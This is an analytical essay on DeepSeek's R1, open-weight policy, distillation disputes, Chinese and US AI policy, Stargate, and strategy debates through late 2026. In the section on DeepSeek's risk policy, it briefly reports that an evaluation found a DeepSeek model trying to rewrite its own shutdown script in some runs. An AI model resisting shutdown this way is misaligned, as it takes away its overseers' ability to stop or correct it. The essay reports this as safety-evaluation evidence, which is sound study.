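He also described a danger that requires no malice. If everyone has a very capable AI, those who give theirs more freedom to act will outcompete those who supervise theirs closely, which puts pressure on everyone to hand over more decisions until people control very little. A company that keeps its weights private can at least restrict how customers use its model, and a government can regulate that company, but neither can control use this way once the weights are public.

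R1 itself did not alarm Mowshowitz much, and he told readers not to panic. He was more worried about DeepSeek's stated aim to "make open-source AGI a reality for everyone", and he saw no plan for doing this safely. The evidence about DeepSeek's internal work was weak. An OpenAI researcher had asked publicly whether the company had any safety researchers, and someone else passed on a story about a former intern. The last stage of R1's training provided better evidence. Mowshowitz noticed that it aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness but not at honesty.

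The argument about removable safeguards is sound, but it doesn't establish how capable a model must be before publishing it becomes a serious danger. In *AI #179 Part 2*, from the summer of 2026, Mowshowitz admitted that this level had "proven higher than I expected". He also expected open models to match Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, within about a year.

### What openness offered

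Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights, because a chat window gives them only text. Mowshowitz later favoured a compromise in which developers let selected researchers examine a model's internals without publishing the weights. That would reduce the danger, but researchers would need each developer's permission, and the weights could still leak.

R1 also showed users its chain of thought, which o1 kept hidden. Mowshowitz often found the reasoning more useful than the answer, and *AI Strategy Updates* noted that it made mistakes easier to catch. DeepSeek had not graded the content of the reasoning, so there was little direct pressure for it to look good, but the text may still not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model can also show its chain of thought without open weights, as Google's closed model Gemini Flash Thinking had done weeks earlier.

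Many supporters of open weights wanted to keep a few companies from controlling AI. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that free weights distribute power "to the compute-rich". Running a model takes chips, and a company with 100,000 chips can run about a thousand times as many copies as one with 100. Mowshowitz thought roon went too far in calling open weights a distraction, because it still matters who can use the best models and for what. Compute matters more for some uses than others, since an economy needs enormous numbers of chips to benefit fully from AI, while a criminal may need very few.

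In July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI ran out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled its model Kimi K3 (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). It published the weights a week later, so companies with more chips could run K3 themselves. In *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk estimated that the rest of the world had 10 to 13 times as much compute as China. American cloud companies are therefore well placed to earn money from Chinese models, even as those models take customers from American AI labs.

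Dean Ball thought that openness had also won DeepSeek influence. He said DeepSeek looked impressive partly because few other leading teams still published detailed research, and he blamed America's culture of secrecy for a loss of "soft power". Mowshowitz agreed that DeepSeek had gained prestige, but thought the information it gave away was worth more. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, more than any other country's, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Schneider doubted that the spread of Chinese models gives Beijing much leverage, because users can easily replace one downloaded model with another.

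By July 2026 Ball was working at OpenAI, and he warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". The warning is compatible with his earlier praise for open research, but he now had a stake in a company that sells access to closed models.

### The distillation dispute

In late January 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" of this. Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek had probably broken the terms, but that calling its work theft was misleading. He considered V3 the real achievement and said it was not a product of distillation at all. He saw R1 as the work of a fast follower, because OpenAI had already shown that training a model to reason could succeed and DeepSeek then found its own way to do it.

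He was right about what made V3 cheap. DeepSeek could not have learned from OpenAI's answers how to divide a network into experts or manage traffic between slow chips. It could not have gotten o1's full reasoning from them either, because OpenAI hid it. But "not at all" is too strong. DeepSeek did use distillation in the last stage of V3's training, though with its own model as the teacher, and outsiders cannot search its training data for text from OpenAI. Distillation was also hard to police. Mowshowitz noted that Sky-T1's makers had broken the same terms when they used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite their examples.

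The dispute returned in 2026, when US officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, accused Moonshot of distilling American models. Anthropic's Amodei wanted the government to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. Nvidia's Jensen Huang defended the practice and compared it to people learning from one another. Each man's position suits his company, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model.

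### Whether Chinese labs would stop publishing

*AI Strategy Updates* forecast that if the United States and China were in an arms race, Chinese labs would stop publishing their best weights around the time they caught up with American ones, because a country racing to AGI would not hand its best system to its rival. Mowshowitz expected the Chinese government to resist open weights because the Communist Party wants to stay in control, and it cannot control or censor a model that runs on other people's computers. He thought the Party had not yet understood what DeepSeek was trying to do.

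Chinese labs were still publishing leading models in the summer of 2026. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, ranked third on tests by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba promised to release the weights of a model almost as large. Schneider estimated in July that Chinese models were five or six months behind, down from nine to twelve in May. The forecast is still untested because Chinese labs have not caught up. It gets some support from Schneider's explanation that the labs originally gave their models away because nobody would have tried them otherwise, since that reason weakens as the models improve.

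In July, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The same month, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in AI. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two.

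In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explained that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but the government would oversee transfers of the underlying technology. Within days, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Mowshowitz was right that Beijing would want control, but the exemption for online services suggests that it worries more about giving away technology than about how foreigners use it.

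### American policy and DeepSeek's own rules

In the summer of 2026 the White House considered banning Chinese open models as a security risk. Nvidia, Microsoft and many other companies signed a letter defending open weights, and OpenAI and Google later joined them. Mowshowitz dismissed the letter as platitudes that its signatories could endorse without giving anything up. Amodei also opposed a ban, because an attacker abroad could still download the model, so a ban would not address the risks that most worried him. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

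The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, showed how hard it is to write one rule for both open-weight and closed models. It would require large providers to be able to shut down their models in an emergency, but in practice it would exempt open-weight models, which nobody can shut down.

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published its own risk policy. It said it would keep releasing open weights, but would compare each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers.

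| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Evidence of a safety margin below critical thresholds, and approval by the committee |

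DeepSeek's strictest tier begins where *AI Strategy Updates* expected Chinese labs to stop publishing, although DeepSeek gives safety as its reason. The lowest tier depends on what other developers have already released. That rule makes some sense, because a weaker model adds little danger when a stronger one is freely available. But every stronger open model raises the level that DeepSeek can publish under its standard procedure, and that level never falls because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. The company also chooses its own ethics committee and does not promise to publish its full analysis of L3 models.

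DeepSeek will test every model without its server filters before publishing the weights. In late November, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them, which suggests that the filters matter. But DeepSeek's tests, as Liu (2026) describes them in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, remove only the filters and leave the model's safety training in place. To answer Mowshowitz's objection, DeepSeek would also have to test what the model can do after someone has trained its refusals away.

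## Stargate, the new administration and the call to rethink strategy

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House. Mowshowitz reported in *AI 100 Meet the New Boss* (2025) that some people claimed R1 was the most important event of that day. The same day, Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, as a letter to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. Biden's order was the basis for the reporting requirements on the largest training runs, and it had given tasks to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. *AI Strategy Updates that You Should Make* noted that the institute still existed but had lost its mandate to do much of its useful work.

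On 23 January Trump signed a new order. It gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and told them to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

Between the two orders, on 21 January, Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI. It planned to invest $500 billion over four years and to begin deploying $100 billion "immediately", according to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). Masayoshi Son, Stargate's chairman and the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, said at the White House that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow, according to Just Security.

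Fortune's *What is the Stargate AI project* (2025) described the first $100 billion as private capital, and nobody announced any federal money. S&P Global (2025) reported that the $100 billion was said to include projects already under way, such as a data center in Abilene, Texas. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, claimed that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, thought the headline figure of $500 billion deserved some scepticism.

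Two days after Stargate's launch, the state-owned Bank of China announced at least 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) of support for the AI industry over five years. Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek Don't Panic*, found it strange that the plan got so little coverage. *AI Strategy Updates* discussed it under the heading "Chinese Stargate?" and included a translation. According to the translation, the support would consist of loans, bonds, equity, leasing and insurance, with at least 300 billion yuan (about $41 billion) in equity and debt financing. The total is not comparable to Stargate's headline figure, because it includes loans and insurance for companies such as robot makers, while Stargate's is for building one AI lab's data centers.

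### Lintz's case for new plans

On 28 January, Alex Lintz published *The Game Board has been Flipped* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. He argued that recent events had made many plans for governing AI obsolete, and probably some plans for technical research too.

Lintz began with how little time might be left before AGI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic had both said they expected it within three years. The researcher Ajeya Cotra thought AI would be able to do 99 percent of fully remote jobs in six to eight years, at least five years sooner than she had estimated in 2023. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was about 2030. Lintz concluded that people should heavily discount plans that take several years to work. He thought even someone who saw only a 30 percent chance of AGI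 within four years might make that scenario a top priority, because preparing for it often does little harm if AGI comes later. Altman and Amodei have an interest in saying that AGI is near, and Lintz admitted that forecasts on the prediction sites had not changed dramatically in recent months. Cotra's revision is therefore his best evidence that expectations had changed.

Lintz's next premise was that the US lead over China had shrunk from about two years, the last estimate he had heard, to 3 to 12 months. Release dates fit that range, since V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o, and R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1. But release dates can understate a lead. A commenter on his post estimated that OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, while DeepSeek released V3 almost immediately after training it. If OpenAI held back its later models for about as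 long, the real gap was around a year, at the top of Lintz's range.

Many safety plans depended on the size of this gap. If American labs are two years ahead, they can pause for a year when their systems become dangerous, work on making them safe, and still be a year ahead. If they are three months ahead, the same pause could leave them nine months behind. Lintz therefore doubted any strategy that relied on a large US lead, whether the aim was to slow down or, as Amodei wanted, to gain a lasting advantage.

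The calculation assumes that Chinese labs would continue at full speed while American labs paused. Lintz raised the possibility that a fast follower would slow down too, because it would have nothing new to copy. He said he did not know whether China could overtake the United States, and he doubted that anyone would ever know well enough to persuade decision-makers that a pause was safe.

He also expected China to be able to steal American model weights, because good enough security would be too difficult and expensive to build in time. This argument does not depend on DeepSeek. Even a two-year lead in research is worth little if a rival can copy the result, although the rival would still need enough chips to run it.

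Lintz called his practical advice "far more speculative" than the rest. He thought that these approaches had become less likely to work:

- cooperation with the European Union and Britain, because Trump was unlikely to copy European rules, and both were already scaling back their plans for fear of retaliation;
- international agreements that people had not designed with Trump in mind;
- a national version of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024;
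- appeals to the American left, at least in the near term.

He recommended these instead:

- explaining the danger to the general public and to right-leaning elites, through media work, demonstrations of dangerous abilities and perhaps a good film;
- building a mass movement;
- taking jobs at the leading labs and organizing for safety inside them;
- making contacts in the Trump administration, or working for it, and writing proposals that suit its interests;
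- finding ways to stop lab leaders or politicians from using advanced AI to seize power;
- using AI tools in safety work, and making risky investments in AI that would pay off, and fund more of that work, if AGI came soon.

The list of things to drop comes almost entirely from the election. DeepSeek's main contribution was a small downgrade of compute governance.

The advice to join a lab rested on another forecast, that companies would keep their best models internal for longer and outsiders would be unable to study them. A commenter asked whether there was any sign of this. By their estimate, Anthropic had kept versions of Sonnet internal for two to nine months, compared with seven months for GPT-4, so there was no clear trend. Lintz's own account of R1 is also evidence against the forecast, since he noted that alignment researchers everywhere could now use a model close to the best.

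### Agreement with China

Lintz thought that a small US lead made an international agreement "far more important than we'd thought", but he could not tell whether it made one more likely. The United States gives up less by accepting limits when it is not confident of winning, but China has less reason to accept them when it might catch up. Either side could also take the lead by cheating for a few months. Lintz saw one hopeful sign in Trump's presidency. Richard Nixon could open relations with Communist China because nobody suspected him of sympathy for communism, and Trump might similarly be able to sign a treaty that a Democrat could not.

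Commenters proposed ways to gain time without a treaty. One wanted the leading labs to promise that whichever first built an AI able to improve itself would share it with the others, and that all of them would then spend a year on alignment before letting it do so. Another user objected that this relied on the companies that had done the most to create the danger, and preferred to lobby the American and British governments to shut the labs down. This user thought the Chinese and Russian governments might then stop too, because they fear rebellion more than they want AGI, and suggested helping them obtain AI for surveillance so that they would have less reason to develop their own. The user saw only "a tiny shred of hope" in this plan, which would also strengthen two authoritarian governments that had not promised to stop.

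*AI Strategy Updates*, published the day before Lintz's post, reached a different conclusion from the same events. It told readers to drop any strategy that relied on the United States and China avoiding an arms race, unless they had a reason to think the current one would stop. It predicted that both countries would nationalize AI companies in some form, and it did not recommend an agreement.

But the post rejected the popular description of Stargate as a Manhattan Project for AGI. It said the Manhattan Project was a secret government program, while Stargate was an announcement that "tech people" were investing a lot, and "Donald Trump happened to be there". The post added that Stargate could still become a Manhattan Project, because the government would not want private companies to build superintelligence on their own and Stargate would be a convenient organization to absorb.

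Mowshowitz worried that panic over DeepSeek would lock the United States into a full race to AGI, in which it would abandon every costly attempt to make AI safe. The mood reminded him of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. In *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday* he noted that Altman had responded to R1 by promising to bring some releases forward, and he took this to mean that OpenAI would go faster with fewer precautions. An earlier release date leaves less time for tests, though it does not prove that a company has skipped any. He also complained of "jingoism" in Washington, where Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, was promising that less regulation would "unleash America".

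After V3 came out, he urged the two governments to talk, a position he summed up as "Pick Up the Phone". He argued that if they did not work together, neither would have any leverage over many of the most important outcomes, and events would largely take their own course, possibly one that humanity would not survive. He allowed that the United States might have no better choice than to race if DeepSeek had a clear path to AGI and meant to publish it, and China would neither stop the company nor make a deal.

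The idea of an AI race predated DeepSeek's success, so a panic in early 2025 could only strengthen it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to the Biden administration after the release of ChatGPT. Officials came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good, and they used chip controls to slow China down.

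On 5 March, two publications argued against racing to win. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argued that collaboration was the rational American response to China's advances. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, posted *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* on LessWrong to introduce a paper he had written with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argued that a state which tried to build superintelligence first would threaten every other state, because it might lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, with anything from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centers. The paper called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured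 destruction.

Lintz thought the US lead was too small to rely on. If Hendrycks is right, even a large lead would not be safe to use, because the more decisive the lead looked, the more reason a rival would have to attack. Hendrycks thought an American Manhattan Project would be especially exposed because its data centers would be easy to find and many of its researchers would have family in rival countries. He also thought states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which might provide some of the benefits of a treaty. But a state can only deter projects it can see, so if labs keep their most advanced systems to themselves, as Lintz expected, a rival may learn of a breakthrough too late or attack because of a false alarm.

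### Whether China was racing

*AI Strategy Updates* treated the Bank of China's plan as a sign that China was waking up to a race for AGI. The plan does not mention AGI, and it reads as industrial policy for a useful technology. The translation lists computing centers and basic research, but also marketing, risk control, robotics, new materials and low-altitude aircraft.

DeepSeek wanted to build AGI and said so. In the spring of 2025, LessWrong users argued about whether the Chinese government did too, under *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI*, a post by the user thedudeabides, according to the response *Towards an understanding of the Chinese AI scene*. Some of the replies date from after March, so the argument is partly retrospective. The post accused well-known members of the community of underestimating China and then failing to admit it. It collected several predictions, including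 one that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing with the United States to develop AGI.

The journalist Garrison Lovely, whose writing was on the list, replied that he had never said China was not racing. He had pointed out that a 793-page report from an American government commission contained no evidence for a commissioner's claim that it was. He was more critical of a comment by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist popular on the site, that he had shared. Gwern had described Chinese science as cautious about bold new ideas but excellent at following up other people's. Lovely thought V3 and R1 did not clearly contradict this, because they had lowered costs without improving on the best models' abilities. He thought Gwern's claim that China had no interest in an AI arms race and felt a "quiet confidence" that it could catch up later had held up less well.

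Gwern's evidence for that part was weak. His source was the physicist Steve Hsu, who had recently visited Beijing. A comment under *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes Hsu describing a quiet confidence that nothing the United States did would stop China's rise, and that China would get its AI training done. People who believe that export controls will fail are not necessarily content to wait.

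Lovely still did not think that DeepSeek showed "China" to be racing. He did not think the United States was racing either, though he thought some American companies were, with varying government support. When thedudeabides asked what would change his mind, he suggested a dramatic step such as moving large amounts of compute into state-owned or state-contracted projects. His example came from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published that April, in which almost half of China's AI compute goes to a single group. Thedudeabides replied that China had caught up, whatever anyone called it.

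Another user had asked for evidence that China was trying to build AGI, rather than useful AI that kept it from falling behind the West. Thedudeabides pointed to the quality of Chinese models and their open weights, but that answer confuses ability with intent. The user replied that both fit either explanation. Open weights may even be evidence against the view that the government is racing to build AGI, since a racing government would want to keep its best models secret.

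Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, did worse than Lovely. He had said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. He replied that when he said it, two years earlier, only Americans had been stoking the race, and he compared his critic to someone who mocks a person for saying in 2006 that there was no recession. The comparison does not quite work, because saying there is no recession describes the present, while a statement about risk is also about what may happen next. But Leahy did say that the world had become worse and that he changed his views often, so it was unfair to accuse him of refusing to update.

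Another commenter wrote that events had proved people wrong to think Chinese AI was too far behind to matter, and that the openness of the Chinese models had surprised them. But the commenter thought it was still only a theory that a Western pause would fail because China would not join it. Beijing's behavior in 2026 supports Lovely's position more than his critic's, because a government in a hurry to reach AGI would be unlikely to have discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips.

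### The forecasts by late 2026

Lintz's estimate of the US lead has held up. In 2026 Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put a new group of Chinese models within a few percent of the leading American ones at release, and that July Schneider estimated the lead at five or six months. These comparisons still leave out unreleased American models. Lintz also suggested that Stargate's money should make people doubt whether Anthropic was a true competitor to OpenAI. That suggestion has held up less well, since by the summer of 2026 the two companies' closed models held the top two places in Artificial Analysis's tests.

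He gave the Democrats a 70 percent chance of winning the House of Representatives in the 2026 midterm elections and a 20 percent chance of winning the Senate. They won both by wide margins, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Lintz's score is

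(0.3² + 0.8²) / 2 = 0.365.

That is worse than guessing, but both results came from the same national vote, and events with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five. His score matters less than his advice to safety advocates, whom he had warned not to alienate the left while courting Republicans, because Democrats could matter again if AGI took longer than a few years. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

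Lintz also expected Trump to be "generally less likely to regulate". In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. Lintz was right that Trump would not follow Europe's example, and a June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but he did not foresee that the administration would control releases case by case without a new law. *AI Strategy Updates* advised assuming that the government would not be cautious. The same events count against that advice, although they fall well short of the nationalization it expected.

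By the autumn of 2025, Stargate was partly running, but most of it was still planned. In September, Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) reported five more sites and local opposition to one in New Mexico over water use and pollution. Two of the eight data centers at Abilene were running, according to *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*, an article from around the same time. The full Abilene site was planned to have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, so about 0.3 gigawatts were in use if the eight buildings are equal in size. By then, OpenAI and its partners were planning 20 gigawatts in all.
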